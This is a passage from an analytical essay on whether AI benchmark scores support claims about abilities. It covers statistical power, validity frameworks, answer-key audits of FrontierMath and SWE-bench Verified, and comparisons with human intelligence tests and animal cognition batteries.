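items, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove 5% of the remaining errors, so they may represent similar progress. Here are the numbers of items needed if the models disagree on 3% of items, and if disagreement shrinks along with the errors:

| Comparison | Gap | Disagreement | Items needed |
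|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 81% | 1 point | 3% | about 2,350 |
| 98% against 98.1% | 0.1 point | 3% | about 235,000 |
| 98% against 98.1% | 0.1 point | 0.3% | about 23,500 |

The top two rows match the figures Bowman and Dahl take from Card and colleagues (2020), a few thousand items for the larger gap and roughly a hundred times as many for the smaller one. But the hundredfold increase assumes that the two models disagree on the same share of items in both cases. Two models that are each wrong on about 2% of items can disagree on at most 3.9%, and to disagree on 3% they would have to fail mostly on different items. If similar models tend to fail on the same items, the bottom row is more realistic, and the increase is tenfold. Even the bottom row requires more items than most benchmarks have.

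The top row is optimistic about how many items are needed, because two models with 80% accuracy may disagree on far more than 3% of items. At 10% disagreement, detecting the one-point gap takes about 7,800 items. With 200 mathematics problems and the same level of disagreement, a tester can reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more.

Bowman and Dahl estimate that a dataset of half a million items with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million, assuming $15 an hour, at least a minute to write an item and 45 seconds for each annotation. At the same rates, 235,000 items would cost about $500,000 and 23,500 about $50,000. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and checking an item in one adversarial dataset at close to $1, against $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary ones, and hope that adversarial benchmarks will last long enough to justify the extra cost. The other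 way to get statistical power is to use harder items, since models' scores have more room to differ when they are far from perfect. This seemed the cheaper option for language tasks in 2021.

### From better benchmarks to better-matched claims

Later proposals start from the claim rather than the dataset. Liu and colleagues (2024) doubted that benchmarks measure their intended constructs. They proposed Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design and wanted designers to choose metrics more rigorously. Salaudeen and colleagues cite this work but think it leaves out people who have to interpret existing benchmarks. Nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim, and a benchmark that fails to measure reasoning may still support a narrower claim. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

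Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They use five kinds of validity evidence and ask which kinds each claim needs most:

- Suppose the claim is that a model answers such multiple-choice questions accurately. The evidence has to show that the questions cover the subjects well (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which helps. But the set may leave out some subfields, and nobody had compared it with other science tests.
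- Suppose the claim is that a high score predicts success elsewhere, such as on a PhD qualifying exam. Then the evidence has to include a correlation with that outcome (criterion validity), and there was none.
- Suppose the claim is that the model has general reasoning ability. This needs construct validity on top of the rest, and GPQA might mostly measure specialist knowledge and memory.

They also ask what happens when people act on a score (consequential validity), for instance if an employer replaces staff with a model because of its GPQA result. They drew only on evidence in the original GPQA paper, so other studies might fill some of the gaps. But they think the deepest gap is that nobody has written down a nomological network for the abilities of AI systems.

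This is a better account of what a benchmark must get right than a pass-or-fail list, because the same dataset can be adequate for one claim and inadequate for another. Its drawback is that a developer can meet the standard by making an uninteresting claim, whereas Bowman and Dahl's criteria at least give developers a reason to improve the benchmark itself.

Most developers don't do either. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers justify their benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences for benchmarks of language models, and found 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 for close reading. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its creators claimed.

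The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and fewer than 10% included complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly thin evidence, such as tasks drawn from real work. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, which is the first step in the carry-over test.

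These percentages are approximate. For most articles one reviewer did the main coding, and on the 46 that two reviewers coded, agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also misses benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. But a difference of a few points wouldn't change the overall pattern.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define what the benchmark measures, measure only that, sample items representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models with statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Several of these spell out Bowman and Dahl's criteria, but the advice to measure only the intended ability adds to them. It matters because models can fail for unrelated reasons. For example, more than a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers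 in a fixed format, which is itself difficult. They suggest testing such skills separately and allowing retries.

Their point about sampling applies directly to mathematics. AIME is a school competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions would not predict how well a model does arithmetic with large numbers, which is hard for language models. Even with a perfect answer key and thousands of items, it could be misleading about mathematical ability.

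The reviewers apply all eight recommendations to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems meant to probe informal reasoning. They praise its new, varied items and its comparisons over repeated runs. They fault it for lacking an error analysis and a reserve of unpublished items, and they note that models do markedly worse on new problems of the same type. They conclude that GSM8K is "generally valid" for grade-school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning need a clearer justification. This conclusion goes further than a critic who trusts only task-level claims about the published items would accept, but many people infer much more from GSM8K scores.

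The amount of advice is now a problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), unrelated to Jo and Wilson's card, gathers 730 recommendations from 52 studies and finds no agreement among them on what counts as an evaluation. It sorts the advice into stages from design to publication, but leaves out tests of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks.

Agent benchmarks seem to have the worst faults. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, which shows that part of a score can come without any ability. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He suggests that losses of validity multiply from stage to stage, so that keeping 70%, 80% and 75% at three stages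 leaves 42%. That figure is only an illustration, because he presents the calculation as a heuristic and could not quantify the grading stage for any benchmark he examined.

### Two repairs in 2026

Bowman and Dahl were not very worried about wrong answer keys. They thought that having several workers label each item would catch most careless mistakes, because most of the tasks they had in mind required only fluency in the language. But some items have unclear instructions, and others divide reasonable people. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", for example, but some officials have argued that it does. If many items are like this, a system can learn which answer annotators usually give and outscore any individual person without understanding more.

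Having ten crowdworkers vote on each answer fails when few people can answer the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI published a corrected version after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. A benchmark can gain statistical power from many easy items or from hard ones, but both make reliable annotation more difficult, because there are more easy items to annotate and hard items are difficult to check.

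Still, this is the kind of repair that Bowman and Dahl wanted. Mathematicians can settle whether an answer is right, and anyone who relied on the old scores now has better ones. But the corrected tier lasted only about three months. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Correcting the answer key also doesn't satisfy the other conditions of validity. Problems with checkable answers can't show whether a model can choose a fruitful question or build a new theory, however many it solves.

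SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. OpenAI released it in 2024 as an improved version of SWE-bench, with problems that software developers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

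The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that works out a different fix. A higher score near the top of the scale may then reflect better recall. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended, and withdrew that recommendation too.

FrontierMath's errors were in the problems and answers, which Epoch AI could correct. OpenAI could in principle rewrite the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, but it can't remove the benchmark's problems from what models have already learned. Those problems have to be replaced, probably repeatedly. Bowman and Dahl's proposal allows for this expense but doesn't remove it.

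Salaudeen and colleagues' approach suggests that the old SWE-bench Verified scores can still support claims about large differences between models, but not small ones. The audit found at least 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the 500. Those problems could not explain the whole gap between a model that scored 20% and one that scored 70%, but they could easily explain a two-point gap between leading models, which is the kind developers advertise.

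## Do benchmarks resemble validated human intelligence tests?

Raji and colleagues could raise the same objection to a benchmark with a corrected answer key and thousands of fresh items, because it would still be a finite set of problems. Human intelligence tests look like a counterexample. Raven's Progressive Matrices, one of the best known, consists of a few dozen puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of patterns that the test-taker has to complete by finding the missing one. Hardly anyone solves puzzles like these at work, yet psychologists use scores on such tests to predict performance at school and on the job, and the predictions are better than chance.

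Raven's puzzles aren't a representative sample of the situations in which people have to think, and neither are 200 mathematics problems. If intelligence tests support claims about thinking in general, they must do so by some means other than sampling, and a benchmark might do so in the same way. But people trust Raven's puzzles because psychologists spent about a century checking how test scores relate to one another and to the rest of people's lives. The analogy supports only benchmarks that have passed similar checks.

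### What psychologists checked, and what benchmarks have

The oldest evidence comes from Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which reported that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. In one set of results, the correlations ranged from 0.40, between music and telling musical pitches apart, to 0.83, between classics and French. None was negative, even though time spent on one subject leaves less time for the others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

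Spearman explained the positive correlations among mental tests with one variable, the general factor, or g. In his model, a person's result on test i is λᵢg plus something specific to that test, where the loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on g. If all the variables are standardized, the correlation between tests i and j should be λᵢλⱼ, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.63. Six tests have six loadings but fifteen correlations, so the data can contradict the model. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman thought that g tapped into "mental energy" but had trouble saying what that was. The statistics don't depend on that idea. Benchmark scores also correlate positively across AI models, and one factor accounts for most of their variation, but researchers disagree about what it represents.

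Later psychologists added more specific abilities below g. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with g at the top, and that the more specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of people's lives. The usual version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Freiesleben took most of his network for reasoning. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter written for the OECD around 2021, describes its three levels, with g at the top, ten broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed.

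Researchers have tested Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities more thoroughly than anything comparable for benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo advises against simply borrowing that hierarchy, because it groups abilities that correlate in people but may not correlate in machines. He and Karina Vold drew up a list of 14 abilities for both people and AI systems, counting two abilities as distinct if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Their list is a reasonable starting point, but they based it on reasoning about which abilities could vary separately, whereas Carroll based his hierarchy on studies of which abilities actually vary separately in people.

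Benchmarks are quite reliable. The overall score on a good IQ test has a reliability of about 0.95, where 1 would mean no random error. A tester can give a model thousands of items without tiring it and can restart it with no memory of the previous attempt, which is impossible with a person. But as Jo and Wilson pointed out, a very stable score can still include the effect of the wording.

A general factor would be of little interest if every battery of tests produced a different one. Johnson and colleagues (2004) studied 436 adults who had taken three batteries based on different ideas of intelligence. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99 or higher, so the batteries identified nearly the same factor. Most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with no such comparison.

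Human intelligence tests also predict job performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), summarizing 85 years of research on hiring, put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues (2022) put it at 0.31. The estimates differ mostly because of a statistical correction. Employers usually have performance ratings only for people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants, which makes the correlation look too small. Earlier researchers made a large adjustment for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that the adjustment was too large because the range of scores was not that narrow in most of the studies.

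These correlations are easier to judge as probabilities. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone with an above-average score has a chance of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of being an above-average worker. That is about 67% at r = 0.51 and 60% at r = 0.31, compared with 50% for a useless test. So IQ tests predict job performance less well than their prestige suggests, and a defender of benchmarks can fairly point out that a benchmark would only need a correlation of 0.31 to match them.

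Few benchmarks have come close to being tested this way, though. That would mean giving a few dozen models the same real work and correlating the quality of their work with their benchmark scores. A few dozen is too few to detect a correlation of 0.31 reliably. Psychologists could detect modest correlations because they had thousands of people, but there aren't thousands of independent AI models.

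### When one score has two meanings

Suppose a test includes this puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Someone who gets it without having seen the puzzle before probably checked the first number that came to mind. The puzzle and its answer almost certainly appear many times in a language model's training data, so the model can produce "five cents" without working anything out.

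Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong human reasoners get the puzzle right 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. If the two types are equally common, a right answer raises the probability that someone is a strong reasoner from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that strong and weak models all get it right 98% of the time because they remember it. A right answer from a model leaves the probability at 50%, so it is no evidence of the model's reasoning ability.

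What the puzzle lacks is measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in different groups. For a score X and an ability ξ, it requires

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of scores. Once someone's ability is fixed, the group they belong to should make no difference to their likely score. Psychologists use this condition to find out, for instance, whether a test is biased against people who are not native speakers. A common way of checking it is to assume that the score on item i is

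Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

and to estimate the baseline αᵢ and the loading λᵢ separately in each group. For the bat and ball, λᵢ is large in people. Among the models in the example it is zero, and αᵢ is close to the maximum.

The central argument of *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) is that it is an error to read a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait until someone has shown that the test measures the same thing in models. The paper compares giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

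Their clearest example comes from personality tests. People answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and in one reference sample the human averages lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Many items are reverse-scored, so agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I tend to be quiet" lowers it. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on half of them and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3, which is within the human range. Matching the human average is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a personality.

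This is a strong objection to comparing models with people, but researchers can investigate the problem. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. But researchers can check whether the human measurement model fits the answers that language models give. Sühr and colleagues also point out that experimenters have an advantage over psychologists because they can intervene, for example by reordering the answer options or by training models on the same extra material so that all of them know the same facts. An experimenter who suspected that a model had recalled the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle could train a copy without the puzzle, which nobody can do with a person.

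Invariance can also fail when a defender compares models only with one another. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gains ten percentage points on law and loses fifty on chemistry answers about 176 more law questions correctly and 152 fewer chemistry questions, so its average across all questions rises. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd that a developer could raise a model's "general intelligence" by training it on legal questions. They conclude that nobody can assume invariance between models tuned on different data.

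They would keep benchmarks, which they agree are good at ranking models on related tasks and have driven progress that way, but they cite evidence that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. They object to calling the result a measurement of intelligence. If a developer wants to use a word for an established human trait, they ask that scores correlate strongly with what that trait predicts in people. Otherwise, they think the developer should define a new trait that distinguishes models. This seems fair, although companies probably wouldn't advertise a model's score on an unfamiliar trait.

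### The program that passed IQ tests

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests instead of celebrating victories at chess and quiz shows. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that researchers had already done so. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe had published a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It was about 960 lines long, and an undergraduate wrote it as a quarter of a semester's work.

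Sanghi and Dowe's program handled two question formats. In one, the test-taker fills in the missing number or letter in a series, and the program compared the series with types it had rules for, such as arithmetic progressions (7, 10, 13, 16) or the Fibonacci numbers. In the other, the test-taker finds a prefix or suffix that completes several words, and the program searched a list of 25,143 words. For all other formats, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from random guessing. Nobody thinks this program had average intelligence.

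The program had not seen the test questions in advance, so contamination doesn't explain its success. Its programmers had studied the test's format, and new questions in the same format would have produced the same inflated score. Keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents a model from reciting answers, but it would not have prevented this inflation.

Detterman might have answered by choosing only the kinds of question that programs still failed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a test to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would distinguish people from current machines, but it would have no particular connection with intelligence, and it would need replacing whenever the machines improved. Bowman and Dahl made much the same complaint about collecting only the items a model gets wrong.

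Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubted that testers could instead choose questions by their loadings on g. Completing a number series loads highly on g in people, but simple programs do it well. Reading distorted text presumably has a very low loading, since people do it without thinking, yet most software couldn't do it in 2012. A loading describes how a test relates to others across a human population, and that relationship needn't hold across machines. They still thought IQ tests were a better guide for AI than chess or quiz shows, and they wanted tests that would work for any subject, human, animal or machine.

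Sanghi and Dowe wrote their 2003 program for two formats, and it could do nothing else, whereas a single language model can answer series, law and chemistry questions and write software. This weakens one of Hernández-Orallo's reasons against giving machines human tests, which was that when people say AI can do A and B, they usually mean that one system does A and a different system does B. That was true of chess engines and image classifiers, but it is much less true now. His other reasons have held up better. Designers can still train a system on data curated for a particular test, and machines still use very different amounts of data and computing power from people.

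People prepare for tests too. Hausknecht and colleagues (2007) found that taking a cognitive ability test a second time raises scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly four IQ points. Schools teach exam technique, and some parents pay for coaching. But a person can practise a few thousand puzzles, while a developer can generate millions and train a model on all of them, so practice may distort a model's scores far more. A defender can reply that training on millions of varied puzzles may have made the model better at reasoning. The score on those puzzles can't establish this, though a test in an unfamiliar format might.

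### Who are the other test-takers?

An IQ score compares a person with a reference group. By convention, the group's average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, so a person who scores 130 did better than about 98% of the group. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an "average" machine ridiculous, because there is no natural population of machines to average over. Anyone can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, so "easy" and "hard" have no fixed meaning for machines either.

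People who calibrate a human test can sample adults of various ages and backgrounds. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many built from a handful of originals. Counting each as a separate test-taker is like calibrating an IQ test on a few large families. It is also unclear whether a model should count as one person or a crowd, since a short instruction can make the same model answer quite differently.

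One solution is to define difficulty without reference to a population of test-takers. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo designed a test of letter series, called the C-test, and graded each series by its complexity, k, roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The series a, d, g, j has k = 9, and the next letter is m. The series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has k = 14, and the next letter is d. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on IQ tests. But the program from 2003 scored slightly better than people on the C-test, so knowing exactly how complex the items were did not ensure that solving them required intelligence.

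Alternatively, a benchmark designer could calibrate a test on a stated population, such as general-purpose language models from the past two years, and claim nothing about other systems. Psychologists also do this, and they renew their norms when the population changes. But norms for AI models would go out of date quickly. A model released a year later could have a different training method and a different pattern of mistakes, and people usually want to know about the newest models.

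### Achievement or intelligence?

Psychologists distinguish intelligence tests from achievement tests, which measure what someone has learned. The two overlap in practice, and college entrance exams mix them. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence, in people and machines alike, as the maximum capacity to reach new goals. They think current scores are better evidence of artificial achievement or expertise than of artificial intelligence, because developers train models extensively on material like the tests.

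Chollet (2019) similarly distinguishes skill from intelligence. He defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two models each solve 170 of the 200 mathematics problems, but one trained on ten million worked solutions and the other on ten thousand. Their skill is equal, but by Chollet's standard the second is far more intelligent. Their scores alone can't show this difference, and companies rarely disclose in detail how they trained their models.

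In people, achievement is a good guide to intelligence. Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general intelligence at age 11 and overall exam results at 16. But English children of the same age have had roughly the same amount of schooling, so differences in what they learned partly reflect how easily they learn. AI models differ enormously in how much training they have had, so there is much less support for inferring intelligence from achievement in models than in children.

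I think the objection succeeds against anyone who calls a benchmark score a measure of intelligence, but the construct-level reading doesn't have to call it that. A model can be good at mathematical reasoning no matter how it acquired the ability, just as an accountant's skill is equally useful to her clients even if it took her ten years to learn.

### Three clinical tests for language models

A study from 2026 is one of the more careful attempts to carry human tests over to language models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular mental functions:

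- Raven's matrices test fluid intelligence. Besides the usual pictures, there was a text version in which each cell holds a string of characters that follows hidden rules.
- In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, without reopening boxes that can't contain one.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker matches cards by a rule that nobody states, such as colour or shape. The rule changes without warning, and the test measures how quickly people adapt.

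They gave the tests to ten models from 2025 and to small groups of people, eleven for the memory and card tests and nine for the text matrices. The score on the memory test is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the share of avoidable mistakes. Someone who finds every token but makes 20 avoidable mistakes in 100 guesses scores 0.8. Here are some of the results for people and two of the models:

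| Test | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices, text, multiple choice | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Matrices, pictures | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Memory, text, hard | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Memory, pictures, hard | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.005 |

The human score for picture matrices comes from an earlier study. The human memory scores come from sessions in which people could see all their previous moves, as the models always could. More of the models reached the human range on the card test.

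Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the text and picture matrices measure the same thing, because fluid intelligence by definition doesn't depend on how a problem is presented. Yet both models beat people on the text version and did far worse than people on the pictures, so even if the two versions measure one ability in people, they don't seem to in models. Presentation also seems to have affected scores on the memory test. On the hard picture version, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's 144 guesses were boxes that didn't exist. Those mistakes came from failing to read the grid, so they are weak evidence about its memory. When the researchers added a text description to the pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99.

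People, by contrast, failed because they forgot which boxes they had opened. When they could see their previous moves, their average on the memory test rose from 0.90 to 0.98. A language model needs its earlier moves in the prompt, so the adapted test no longer requires remembering anything. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the adapted test measures the other half of working memory, using information to act towards a goal. The adaptation is sensible, but "working memory" means something narrower for the models than for the people.

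They also checked whether models and people found the same versions of the tests hard. Pairs of people largely agreed, with a median rank correlation of 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) and GPT-5 (0.72) agreed with people about as well, while the other eight models had correlations near zero or below. This is a rough check on measurement invariance, and it suggests that invariance may hold for some models but not others. Scores also varied a great deal between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the memory test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs. Newer models may well have overcome the trouble with pictures.

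Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven ordinary benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as evidence that their tests predict general capability, but with ten models the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. The evidence for their claim that the tests measure distinct abilities is weaker. They paired each test with an existing benchmark that should need the same ability. The correlation was 0.43 for the memory test and 0.24 for the card test, and neither differed significantly from zero.

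The picture matrices did better. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and at only 0.09 with the general average, as we would expect if the matrices and ARC-AGI-2 both measured abstract reasoning. But only six models had scores on both tests, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while the others all scored below 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation falls to about 0.65 across five models, which is too few to rule out a true correlation of zero.

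## What do tests of animal minds show about measuring nonhuman abilities?

Psychologists designed IQ tests for people and checked them on people, which is why a language model's score on one is hard to interpret. Researchers who study animals can't simply borrow human tests either. A rat can't read a question, follow an instruction or explain its answer. Psychologists still say that rats have spatial memory, and they infer this from what rats do in mazes. A defender of ability claims about AI can treat this as a precedent:

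1. Scientists are justified in attributing some abilities to animals because of how the animals behave in tests.
2. Those animals aren't human, and nobody can give them verbal instructions or ask them how they solved a task.
3. So a subject doesn't have to be human, or able to take instructions, for a test to reveal its abilities.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, think that much research on animal minds implies a "cognition thesis", that cognition can arise in many differently built systems if their parts are arranged appropriately. Researchers looked for cognition first in primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and recently in plants, bacteria and slime moulds. A sceptic might see the most recent cases as a reason for caution, especially since Voudouris and colleagues say that researchers "stretched and adapted the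 definition of cognition" along the way.

The numbered argument doesn't depend on the cognition thesis. It removes one reason for refusing to attribute abilities to AI models, but it doesn't show that any model has an ability or that an ordinary benchmark could detect one. Whether benchmarks can detect abilities depends on whether they have the features that justify inferring abilities from test results in animals.

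Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe three principles behind animal experiments. One of their examples is the radial-arm maze, where a rat looks for food in corridors leading out from a centre. A rat with good spatial memory doesn't return to arms it has already explored. Before crediting the rat with spatial memory, experimenters need to know that it meets basic requirements, such as being able to walk and see, and wanting food. The task must also require spatial memory, and they have to rule out other routes to success, such as following the smell of the food. A developer who publishes a set of mathematics problems can usually assume that a language model can read them, but seldom rules out other ways of getting the answers.

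### One battery for many species

The best-known attempt to measure many abilities in several species is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007. According to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, it has 16 tasks on two scales, and Herrmann and colleagues gave it to the largest sample of great apes that anyone had tested. The physical scale covers abilities such as remembering where food is, comparing quantities and using tools, and the social scale covers abilities such as following another's gaze and understanding pointing.

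Herrmann and colleagues gave physical and social tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did better than both ape species on most of the social ones. If children were generally more intelligent, they should have led on both scales. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues concluded their results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis.

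Sixteen tasks can't represent a chimpanzee's whole life, but the battery is still informative because the chimpanzees trailed the children on the social scale and not on the physical one. A flaw that affected every task, such as apes being less interested in the rewards, would have put them behind on both. A flaw that affected only the social tasks is harder to rule out. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

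Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species, as well as to parrots and ravens. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave the same tasks to three species of lemur, which are more distantly related to us than monkeys are. The monkeys' results could mean that monkeys are cleverer than people thought, or that the battery is bad at detecting what apes do better. Giving many species the same tasks doesn't establish that the tasks measure the same ability in each species.

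Some researchers reduce the battery to a single number. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* describes 99 chimpanzees, each given one average score across nine physical and four social tasks. This may be reasonable for comparing chimpanzees with one another, but an average dominated by physical tasks would have hidden most of the difference between children and apes in the 2007 results.

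### Do animals have a general factor?

Averaging scores across tasks makes more sense if one general ability affects them all, as Spearman thought one does in people. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues looked for such a factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey. The tamarins did 11 tasks, including reaching around a transparent barrier for food and grabbing a swinging raisin. The estimated loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variation that the factor accounts for, which here ranged from 6% to 29% and averaged about 13%. In human test batteries the average is closer to half.

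All 11 loadings were positive, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model computes each loading as the square root of a share of variance, which cannot be negative. In a more demanding check, Banerjee and colleagues used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task, and were right 64.5% of the time. Some success was guaranteed because the estimates came from the same results. But when the researchers repeated the procedure on 10,000 sets of random numbers, only 2.4% of the sets gave a higher rate. This suggests a real but small general factor.

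The evidence from mice is stronger. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) describes several experiments in which mice did five learning tasks. Performance correlated positively across all five, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variation. Mice that did well on these tasks also tended to do well on tests of working memory.

Flaim and Blaisdell's results with 22 pigeons were mixed. The pigeons learned which pictures went together, adjusted when the rewarded colour switched, remembered a colour over a delay, and pecked at a target as fast as they could. Some of the correlations were negative, and an analysis of all the tasks produced two components, neither of them general. The researchers then left out reaction time because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. Without it, every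 measure loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for about 45% of the variation. But the remaining four measures came from only three tasks, and the picture task had loadings of just 0.16 to 0.25. Even with four unrelated measures, the first component would account for at least 25% of the variation, and usually more in a sample this small.

A review by Burkart and colleagues (2017) found the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but held that researchers still had to validate the interpretation of the statistical factor. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, found one factor that accounted for 59.5% of the variation in performance among 38 wild pied babblers, an African bird. They used only three tasks, so that percentage isn't comparable to one from a larger set. More usefully,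 the factor was related to something outside the tasks, as birds with lower scores raised more fledglings per year. Soravia and colleagues think this may reflect a trade-off between cognition and reproduction.

The most worrying result for supporters of a general factor comes from pheasants. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, gave nine tasks to 31 chicks raised under the same conditions. In one task, green marked the well that held a mealworm and blue marked the empty one. Another was identical except that it used yellow and pink. If both tasks measure how well a chick learns about colours, the chicks that were quick at one should have been quick at the other, but the correlation was −0.07. For two versions of a task in which the rewarded colour switched, it was 0.13. By Bowman and Dahl's carry-over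 standard, at least one test in each pair is a poor measure of the ability.

van Horik and colleagues then analysed every possible set of six tasks from the nine. Of the 84 sets, 14 produced a single factor that beat chance, and it accounted for about 29 to 36% of the variation, similar to what other studies had reported as general intelligence. An experimenter who happened to choose one of those 14 sets could have announced that pheasants have general intelligence. With any of the other 70, the same experimenter would have found nothing. The study has its own weaknesses, because 31 birds are few for this kind of analysis and another 169 chicks didn't complete all the tasks. But many studies that did find a general factor in birds used even fewer animals.

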